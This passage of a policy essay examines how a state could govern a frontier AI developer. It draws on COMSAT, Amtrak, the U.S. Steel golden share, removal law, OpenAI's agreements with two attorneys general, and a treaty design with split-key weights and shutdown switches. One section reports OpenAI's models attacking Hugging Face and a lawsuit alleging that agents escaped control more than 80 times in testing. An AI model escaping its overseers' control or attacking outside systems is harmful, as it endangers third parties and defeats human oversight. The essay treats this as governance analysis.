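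Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the vote from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, needed only 8.5 percent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it forever. A state could limit its veto over an AI developer in the same way, for instance by letting officials hold up a release for 60 days, after which the company could go ahead if its independent directors agreed.

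There is little evidence that COMSAT's three presidential directors changed much. President Johnson's first choices were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the AFL-CIO labor federation and the president of the University of California. All three had demanding jobs elsewhere, and they needed five more votes for a majority. Histories of COMSAT mostly credit its engineers, managers and government negotiators. The law professor Herman Schwartz examined the arrangement in 1965 and was skeptical of government-appointed directors on private boards. The Union Pacific Railroad had already given reason for doubt. It had five government directors in the 1860s while insiders overcharged it through their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and a newspaper, rather than the directors, exposed the scheme.

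Board discussions are private, so the directors may have had influence that historians cannot see, but the government had more obvious ways to steer COMSAT. The 1962 act let the president supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments and let the Federal Communications Commission regulate its rates. COMSAT also depended on NASA for launches. Three part-time directors at an AI developer would probably matter even less unless they had their own technical staff, because they would rely on the managers they were supposed to question.

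COMSAT lost its special position under new agreements that took effect in 1973, which capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management to Intelsat itself by 1979. Lockheed Martin bought COMSAT in 2000, after Congress lifted the limits on who could own it.

### When a company becomes part of the government

COMSAT remained a private company when the government appointed three of its fifteen directors, but appointing a majority can change a company's legal status. The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, which concerned the passenger railroad Amtrak. The federal statute that created Amtrak declared, as COMSAT's did, that the company was not a government agency.

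The artist Michael Lebron signed a contract to display his work on the Spectacular, a very large billboard in New York's Penn Station. Quimbee's case summary, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, explains that Amtrak had the right to review the work first. Lebron's design attacked the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes, and Amtrak rejected it under its ban on political advertising there. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government but not from private companies. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether Amtrak's actions "are subject to the constraints of the Constitution," as Justice Scalia put it.

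In 1995 the US Supreme Court decided, by eight votes to one, that Amtrak is part of the government for First Amendment purposes. A company has this status if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The president named six of the nine directors, and the government chose two more as the holder of Amtrak's preferred stock. The statute said Amtrak was not an agency, but this made no difference because Congress cannot exempt a government-controlled body from the Constitution.

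The Court contrasted Amtrak with Conrail, a freight railroad Congress set up in the 1970s. The government appointed a majority of Conrail's board too, but only until federal loans fell below half of the company's debt. Conrail's federal directors also had the same job as the others, to run the railroad at a profit for its shareholders.

If Congress chartered an AI developer in the national interest and the president always named five of its nine directors, the developer would resemble Amtrak much more than Conrail. As a result, its control over its models' output would change in several ways.

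The First Amendment does not stop a private developer from banning a customer for criticizing the president, or from letting its model write speeches for only one party. For a developer in Amtrak's position, the ban would very likely be unconstitutional. A rule against all campaign material would be more likely to survive a challenge. Lebron lost when his case went back to a lower court, because the billboard was not a public forum and Amtrak had generally kept political advertising off it.

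Refusing to help with a chemical weapon should also remain lawful. Refusing to write offensive jokes would be harder to defend, since most offensive speech is legal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the government could not deny a name a trademark on the grounds that it disparaged people.

Officials might still gain control over the model's own opinions. When the government speaks for itself, it can take sides. If a user asks whether the president's tariffs are a good idea, the developer could make the model praise them and claim that the answer is government speech. But if the same user asks for help with a letter opposing tariffs, the letter seems to be the user's speech. Many requests fall between these two, and courts would have to decide which answers count as government speech.

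If the developer counted as a government body, users would gain protection from it, but it would lose a defense against orders from the president. A private company can argue that an order to change its model's political answers violates its freedom of speech, though courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. A government body generally has no First Amendment rights against the government.

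A legislature could avoid this by taking four of the nine seats, or by taking five and giving one up on a fixed date. But a state with four seats and a broad veto might have nearly as much influence as one with five, and users would have no constitutional rights against the company.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share can give a state influence over a company even when the state has only one board seat or none. Britain has a golden share in the defense company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales (Holland & Knight, 2025), but they are rare in the United States. The US government got its first in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a national security agreement with the government.

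The companies did not release that agreement, according to PBS's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel*. But U.S. Steel's corporate charter is public, and S&P Global (2025) summarized its terms. The company needs written consent to change its name, move its headquarters, reduce its promised investment, or materially change where it gets raw materials and steel. It also cannot close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035, except for temporary idling and acts of God. American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover* also lists moving jobs or production abroad and buying American competitors among the restricted actions.

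Under the charter, the consent must come from Trump personally, or from someone he selects, while he is president. The authority passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments only after he leaves office, as The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* explains. *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) quotes Trump's June 2025 description of the share as one "which I control."

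The share also lets President Trump appoint and remove one director. The companies had announced an independent director, but in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) chose David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and put a Commerce under secretary in charge of the vetoes. Both keep these roles as long as they work for the government, "unless I direct otherwise." Shapiro is plainly not independent of the president, though he may be of Nippon Steel.

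The duties of the company's other leaders are less clear. In a CBS News interview, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, Burritt said that they have "a fiduciary duty to national security" and another to Nippon Steel. A *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, similarly argues that the share obliges the company to act loyally in the government's interest as a stockholder. That seems overstated, because a veto only lets the government block a decision. A duty of loyalty would require managers to look for ways to serve the government, and the published list of consent rights doesn't include that requirement.

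### What happened at Granite City

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, although it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the company's chief executive, David Burritt, said he would not allow the shutdown and warned that Trump would use the golden share. Within days the company reversed its decision. This account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as reported in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025).

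Others explain the reversal differently. The United Steelworkers (2025) credited their own campaign, which included contacting politicians and planning a rally with hundreds of members. Burritt later told CBS News that the president had not vetoed the decision. At an event marking a year since the purchase, Lutnick described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out." When a reporter asked whether the government had exercised the share, he answered "a little bit," but indicated that it had not needed to, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

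The government may therefore never have issued a formal veto. The threat of one probably still mattered, if the Journal's sources are right that Lutnick called before the company changed its mind. According to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), Burritt said in April 2026 that the share had not altered the company's strategy, though he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the person who holds the veto. He has also acknowledged that closing a plant would require approval.

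The agreement has had effects beyond the listed decisions. By September 2026, it was complicating the United Steelworkers' contract talks with U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Cleveland-Cliffs never agreed to a golden share.

### A veto list for an AI developer

For an AI developer, the acts requiring the state's consent might include mergers, moving abroad, selling model weights, changing the company's safety mandate, and starting a training run above some size. U.S. Steel's charter makes any listed act void from the start if it is done without consent. This works well for a merger or a change of name, which a court can undo, but not for publishing a model's weights, because no court can recall the copies. To prevent that, the state would also need physical control over the weights,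 such as a second key held by an official.

The *Harvard Law Review* article praises golden shares for their flexibility. A company can try to persuade the holder of a veto to allow something that a fixed rule would forbid in all circumstances. That could be useful in AI, where officials may not know in advance which models will be dangerous. But it also makes the company dependent on the veto holder's goodwill. An official who refuses consent to a new data center could be worried about security or annoyed about the model's answers, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. Requiring the official to give written reasons and decide within a fixed time would help.

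The government also had unusual leverage to demand conditions in the U.S. Steel deal, because the buyer was foreign and courts cannot review a president's finding that such a purchase threatens national security. It has no such leverage over an American AI developer that is not for sale to foreigners. To get a similar share in that developer, the government would have to offer something in return, such as money or an exclusive license, or get Congress to require it.

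### China's special management shares

Paoli lists Britain, Brazil and China as countries that have long used similar arrangements. In China, state-backed investors have bought "special management shares" in technology companies, typically 1 percent of a domestic subsidiary. In 2020, a state-backed firm paid 10.7 million yuan for such a stake in a subsidiary of the social media company Weibo. Weibo told American investors in its annual reports that the stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and to veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

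In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, which went to an official from China's internet regulator. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said the stake covered only its services in China. An investor linked to the same regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both companies now develop leading AI models.

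A state can get a board seat and a veto through these shares for very little money, but it is hard to know how much they add to its power, since Chinese regulators could already order companies to remove posts or suspend services. The director may mainly give the state earlier information and a chance to object privately before anything is published.

An American copy of Weibo's content veto would face a constitutional problem. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article, the government's share in U.S. Steel is legally safe partly because its terms do not seem to affect any of the company's constitutional rights. A veto over a private developer's political answers would directly affect freedom of speech, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. To use that protection, the developer would have to be willing to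 sue a government that could veto its next merger.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

If a state appoints directors, it can stagger their terms to make it harder for one leader to choose most of them. With nine directors serving staggered nine-year terms, one seat opens each year. A president would name four directors in a four-year term, one short of a majority, and would name the fifth in the first year of a second term.

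If one seat opens each year and no director leaves early, a one-term president would appoint four directors. That would be a majority of a seven-member board with seven-year terms. Nine is the smallest odd number of seats that would keep those four appointees in the minority.

Some directors will leave early, though. Five of the nine seats are not due to open during a president's four-year term. If each of those five directors has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five stay for the full term is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The president therefore has a 64 percent chance of filling at least one extra seat and ending the term with a majority. Even if the annual chance of leaving is only 2 percent, the president has a 33 percent chance of gaining a majority. A state can prevent this by letting the remaining directors fill an early vacancy until the departing director's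 term would have ended.

On a nine-member board, a president with four appointees needs the support of only one other director for a majority. Requiring six votes for important decisions would raise that to two. This would make control harder to get, but it would also let any four directors block a decision that the company urgently needs.

All of this assumes that directors keep their seats until their terms end. If the president can remove them at will, the nine-year term does little more than limit how long they can serve. He can dismiss all nine directors on his first day and, once the Senate has confirmed replacements, have a board made up entirely of his own appointees.

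### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, American law let Congress protect the members of many commissions from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and the commission's other Democrat without alleging any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued.

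On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot answer for how subordinates use it unless he can dismiss them. The commission's members exercise executive power because the commission makes binding rules, investigates businesses and brings lawsuits for the United States.

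In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the founders disagreed about it more than the majority admitted. She also asked how an official could tell which offices the ruling covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

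The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the central bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," according to the Congressional Research Service. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because the administration lost for not letting Lisa Cook, the governor it fired, argue her case. In an earlier order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the Court described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that followed the first two national banks. An AI developer that Congress made quasi-private would still lack that two-century history.

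### Does the ruling reach a company's directors?

The ruling covers people who exercise executive power, a term the Court declined to define exactly. It held that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." It also accepted that some offices Congress creates might not have such power.

The US Supreme Court can treat a body as part of the government even if it is legally a company. In 2010 it did so with the board that oversees American auditors, which Congress had set up as a private nonprofit corporation, and struck down part of its members' protection from removal. In 2015 it held that Amtrak was a governmental body for questions about the separation of powers as well as free speech.

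If a developer licensed other laboratories, inspected them or ordered them to stop training, the president could therefore almost certainly remove any presidentially appointed directors at will. That would be a good reason to give those tasks to a separate regulator, though its leaders would also answer to the president.

A state-chartered developer that only trained and sold models is a harder case. It would not enforce anything, so Congress could argue that its directors were running a business rather than executing the law. A president could answer that the directors were spending public money on a national project and that voters would hold him responsible for the result. I think Congress would have the better argument only if a court took the Supreme Court's definition literally, and no frontier developer could count on that.

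The ruling applies less clearly to a few presidential directors at a mostly private company, as at COMSAT, because they share control of a business and have no government authority of their own. It does not cover directors elected by shareholders. But even where the Constitution allows directors to be protected from removal, a company's charter can let the president remove them. Trump can remove his director at U.S. Steel, for example, because the golden share allows it.

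The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress could limit a president's influence. Congress could require Senate consent to appointments, a quorum (a minimum number of members for a valid decision), or a supermajority vote. A supermajority rule does little if the president can replace everyone who votes against him. A quorum is more useful, because a Senate that dislikes the replacements can refuse to confirm them and leave the board without enough members to act.

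The Tennessee Valley Authority's nine-seat board needs five members for a quorum, which it lost in spring 2025 after Trump fired directors. The authority kept producing electricity, but its board could not make major new decisions for months. At an AI developer, the effect of losing a quorum would depend on what managers may do without the board. Frontier work would halt if managers need board approval for every large training run, but would continue without the board's check if they may proceed unless it objects.

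## Legal terms that are hard to change

Long terms of office and supermajority rules protect a developer's board only while the law that sets them stays in force. The next Congress could repeal that law by an ordinary majority if the president agreed. A state therefore needs legal terms that are hard to change if it wants its arrangement to outlast the officeholders who made it, and the developer may want such terms just as much.

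### Why both sides want fixed terms

Suppose a state asks its chosen developer to build a $50 billion data center and promises to pay $60 billion to use it. Nobody else would pay more than $20 billion. The developer can turn down a bad offer before construction, but afterward it will accept anything over $20 billion. The state can then demand a lower price than it promised, a problem known as hold-up.

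If *q* is the chance that the state will cut its payment from the promised $60 billion to $20 billion, the developer expects to receive 60 − 40*q* billion dollars. That covers the $50 billion cost of the data center only if *q* is 25 percent or less. If the developer thinks *q* is 50 percent, it will build only if the state promises at least $80 billion, which gives the state more reason to break its promise. If the developer fully trusted the state, it would build the same data center for just over $50 billion.

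Economists call a promise credible when whoever made it would find it difficult or expensive to break. The classic study, Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), examines English government borrowing. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend to them and often repaid late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the government's money, and kings soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1731.

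North and Weingast concluded that lenders trusted the king once he could no longer cheat them. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Glorious Revolution. People may take that long to trust good institutions, which is too long for an AI developer deciding whether to build a data center this year.

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller (1994) studied a closer parallel, telephone regulation in five countries. They found that private companies invest when the law limits the regulator's discretion, those limits are hard to change, and courts or similar bodies can enforce them. The best legal instrument varies by country. Chile put detailed pricing rules in a statute because its divided political institutions made statutes hard to amend. In Britain, one party usually controls Parliament and can quickly change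 any statute, so the government put British Telecom's price limits in the company's license. The regulator could change the license only if the company agreed or a separate competition commission found that the public interest required it.

A state can agree to terms so firm that it later has to negotiate to change them. In 1988 Jamaica gave its telephone company an exclusive 25-year license with a guaranteed return of 17.5 to 20 percent on shareholders' equity. The company invested heavily, but the country had to negotiate an early end to the monopoly in 1999.

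By this reasoning, an American AI developer should want its terms in a statute, because Congress rarely manages to pass or repeal one. Executive orders and export controls can change within weeks, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The public has the opposite fear, that a powerful company will renegotiate its own duties. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. In 2024, by then the best-known AI company in the world, it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. A sole national developer could ask the state for similar changes with much more leverage, for example by refusing to build the next model unless officials relaxed a safety rule. A term that officials cannot waive gives them a reason to refuse.

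### Who can change each kind of term

| Instrument | Who can change it in the United States | What a broken promise costs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Usually nothing, since repeal is lawful |
| Charter granted by statute | The legislature, if it kept the right to amend; otherwise a state needs the company's consent | A court may strike down a state's change |
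| Contract | Both parties together | Damages, often years later |
| The company's own articles | Its directors and shareholders, plus anyone with a veto | Nothing, since the articles bind the company |
| Constitutional provision | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | A court can strike down the law that violates it |
| Treaty | The member countries, by the treaty's own rules | Retaliation by other members, but seldom a remedy in American courts |

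The most durable legal instrument is not always the best, because mistakes in it are hard to correct. A constitutional amendment on AI would need the approval of 38 states, and so would any correction to it. A treaty is less durable inside the United States than it looks, because a later statute can override it and presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without asking Congress. A charter can also be easier to replace than it sounds. The BBC's charter lasts about a decade, and ministers draft the next one.

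The company's articles are useful for terms that directors must follow every day, such as a duty to put safety before profit. But shareholders can vote to remove the duty unless someone outside the company has a right to block changes to the articles. A golden share is one way to grant that right.

### What the Supreme Court lets a legislature promise

The US Constitution forbids states, but not Congress, from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts." The Supreme Court applied this clause in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), after New Hampshire tried to take over a private college. A royal charter of 1769 had given the college twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816 the state raised the number to 21, let the governor and his council fill the new seats, and added a board of overseers with a veto. The Court ruled five to one that the charter was a contract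 and that the state could not change it without the college's consent.

A state can thus promise a developer that officials will not pack its board, and a court will void a law that breaks that promise. But Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States soon did this routinely, and Congress did it in the 1962 act that created COMSAT. A modern charter is therefore about as easy to change as any statute, unless its drafters deliberately leave that power out.

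*Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837) shows how narrowly courts read such promises. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and it later extended the company's right to collect tolls to 70 years. In 1828 it let another company build a bridge nearby that would soon be free to cross. The old bridge's owners lost their income and argued that their charter implied a monopoly. The Supreme Court ruled against them four to three because the charter did not mention a monopoly, and they got no compensation.

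Chief Justice Roger Taney worried that if old charters carried implied monopolies, turnpike companies could sue the new railroads for taking their traffic. Justice Story replied in dissent that nobody would invest in risky public works if the state could destroy their value as soon as they succeeded. Both points apply to frontier AI. A license to train advanced models would not by itself stop the state from licensing a second developer, so a company that wants exclusivity needs an explicit term granting it. A legislature should hesitate to grant that term if it may need to admit a better technology in three years.

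It is even harder for a state to give up its power to regulate safety by contract. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi outlaw lotteries soon after the state had sold a company a 25-year charter to run one, because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Since the 1930s, the Court has also let states alter contracts for reasonable public purposes. A state that promised never to restrict a developer's models would therefore probably not be bound by that promise.

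During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by agreeing to let the buyers count an accounting item called goodwill toward the capital that the law required. In 1989 Congress ended this treatment, which left some of the buyers below the minimum. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, did not win its $381 million until 2004.

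Under *Winstar*, a federal agency could agree to pay a developer's unrecovered data-center costs if Congress ended the developer's exclusive license early. Congress would keep its power to end the license. The contract would have to state clearly that the government bears the risk of a change in the law. Congress would probably also have to approve the agreement, because federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

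Damages protect the developer's investors better than they protect the public. Money can replace a lost data center, but it can't retrieve model weights that leak because the developer broke a promise to guard them.

### Binding later legislatures

A legislature might instead pass a law that its successors can repeal only by a supermajority. Most American judges and scholars think this would not work, because each Congress has the same power as the last. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that the traditional rule against such laws has no good basis in the Constitution's text or history. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign long contracts, sell public land or build dams. Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to treat statutes differently, and thought the power to entrench them would help legislatures make credible promises.

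In the main reply, *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that a supermajority rule for repeal is fair only if the law needed a supermajority to pass. Otherwise 51 senators could pass a law that takes 67 to repeal, and a party about to lose an election would have a strong incentive to do so. The Constitution also binds later majorities, but only because its supporters first had to win unusually broad agreement.

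For a single AI developer, the reply seems stronger than the original argument. A governing party with friends at one company could lock in that company's monopoly by one vote, and its opponents would need years to undo it. But entrenching privileges is more dangerous than entrenching duties. If a narrow majority entrenched the developer's duty to admit inspectors, the worst result would be some unnecessary inspections.

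### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State charity law produced the closest thing to entrenched public terms at a frontier developer. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Because American states supervise nonprofits, it needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. They agreed in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

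The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

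The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI covers the same ground and adds procedures.

| Subject | California's term |
|---|---|
| Safety committee | A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions; the attorney general gets a copy, and advance notice of any material change to its authority |
| Notice | The nonprofit gives at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its own rights, or a move out of California |
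| Review | The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter |
| Disputes | The state court in San Francisco decides them |
| Ending the agreement | Both parties must consent in writing |

OpenAI cannot end this agreement alone, which makes it firmer than a company policy. But the attorney general only has a right to notice of changes and cannot veto them. The nonprofit may make a change 21 days after submitting a complete notice, unless he finds legal grounds to stop it. Delaware's notice term is looser because it doesn't specify a number of days.

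OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is weaker in the memorandum than in the public announcement. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California." Under the memorandum, that commitment is subject to both boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission, and a move requires only notice.

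The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board is free to give up. Without them, the nonprofit would lose its power to appoint the company's directors and to approve changes to the company's mission. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control and so require the 21 days' notice. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would be on both sides of the decision.

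No amendment to the terms is known. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, its second director with no seat on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement of two such directors within a year. California's wording is less clear, because it requires one "current" nonprofit director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant people already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not count, although even the campaigners accept that he does. The memorandum also obliges the company to lend the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The campaigners claim that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but it has no such clause.

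Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitored the restructuring, was pleased that the mission-only rule went into the company's certificate of incorporation. The rule now binds future directors regardless of their views on the memorandum.

The first serious test was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena. California sued on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). It did not sue for breach of the memorandum, which mostly sets out who makes safety decisions and places few requirements on what they decide. The safety committee may halt a release but does not have to, and this attack happened during testing.

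The memorandum also promises the attorney general "timely information" before his regular meetings with OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, yet gave little more than public material in response to subpoenas. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled yet.

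California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. A judge could count many more violations, perhaps one for each misled customer, and could also order the company to change its practices and give up profits. A state drafting terms for a sole developer could avoid this uncertainty by stating the penalties at the start.

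### The votes in MacAskill's treaty

William MacAskill's draft treaty would entrench terms between governments. The international project he favors as a way to pause safely would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that do not train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be offered in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

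In the plan set out in Forethought's January 2026 note, votes are in proportion to equity and most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Under the note's main text, major decisions, which include releasing a model's weights and setting limits on the values it learns, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need the support of at least five others. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

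This omission could give the United States complete control, because companies and individuals would get equity without votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only the other 77 percent would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent. This is just over two-thirds, so it could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The same thing could happen before any of the 23 percent is sold, if unsold equity has no votes. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would count. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and these countries don't have to be members. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 percent of the investment, and no country would get that much from the reserved equity. Even India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about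 0.9 percent.

| Who holds the 23 percent for sale | Do countries in good standing vote? | Equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries hold all of it | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Countries hold 11, companies 12 | No | 78 | 66.7% |
| Companies hold all of it, or it is unsold | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies hold all of it, or it is unsold | No | 67 | 77.6% |

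The United States reaches two-thirds of the votes whenever 78 percent or less of the equity carries votes. For this to happen, companies would have to hold at least 22 of the 23 points if the reserved equity carries votes, or at least 12 if it does not.

Copying the founders' condition into the treaty would solve most of the problem. Intelsat's interim rule would also work, since it required a fixed share of votes from members other than the United States, and nonvoting shares cannot change that requirement. A smaller problem would remain, because the draft does not specify who decides whether a question is major. If a simple majority does, the United States could classify an awkward question as ordinary and then decide it alone.

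### Split weights and shutdown switches

The United States could also ignore the treaty. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and no international court could send troops to reclaim it. MacAskill therefore adds two technical safeguards in his main text, though not in the treaty. If it proves feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centers.

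Cryptographers know how to split a secret key in this way. Suppose the key is the number 7. A dealer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). One point is consistent with every possible key, so a person who has only one learns nothing about the key. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. If six of nine founders must agree, the dealer would use a curve whose highest power is *x*⁵, since it takes six points to determine one.

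A split key protects a stored model well, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Special chips can keep the decrypted weights hidden from the computer's owner, but a government that has the building, the engineers and plenty of time could attack the chips.

The switches could also be used by mistake or out of spite. If any one of the nine leaders could stop the project, and each had a 2 percent chance per year of doing so for one of those reasons, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a year would be about 17 percent (1 − 0.98⁹). Requiring two leaders to act together would make such shutdowns much rarer, but a country trying to prevent a shutdown would have fewer leaders to win over.

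These safeguards bind where law would not, at least for a while, because a missing key stops a breach immediately, while a treaty only lets other countries complain afterward. The United States could still seize its half of the data centers, remove the switches and train a new model. If the original had used all of the project's computing power, training the replacement would take about twice as long as training the original. The other founders could use those months to cut off supplies. They include the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This threat would be a real deterrent unless the United States had already copied the weights.

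A single country could use the same method by splitting the key to its developer's weights among the company, the regulator and a court-appointed trustee, with any two able to unlock them. The company could not then sell the weights in secret, and a president who controlled the regulator would still need the company or the trustee to unlock them.

### Terms that can keep up with the technology

Entrenching legal terms is dangerous when the people who write them do not understand what they are regulating. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress designed for home taping. Personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and they want governments to have flexible powers and enough expertise to use them. They add that this expertise takes years to build, so a state cannot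 wait until the risks are obvious.

But flexible powers bring back the original problem. If a regulator can rewrite a developer's duties every six months, investors will fear that it will change the terms after they have committed their money, and the developer will spend those months lobbying. Under a compromise based on the British license, the regulator could propose a change at any time, but if the developer objected, the change would go ahead only if an independent body found that it served the public. A two-year inquiry would be too slow for frontier AI, so the body would have to decide within weeks, and the regulator would need the power to act in an emergency.

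A sunset date ends a term automatically unless somebody renews it, so whoever wants to keep the term has to argue for renewal. Privileges such as exclusivity should therefore expire by default, which leaves the developer to make the case for keeping them. The developer's safety duties should continue by default, because if they lapsed, the public would have to argue for renewing them, and a few lawmakers friendly to the company could free it from those duties by blocking a vote.

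Under a scheduled review, the old terms stay in force while the parties negotiate. Intelsat's 1964 agreements required the United States to convene talks on a permanent arrangement. As Forethought recounts, the agreements also fixed some principles in advance, including protection for members' investments. Talks began in 1969 and led to the 1973 terms, which reduced American power.

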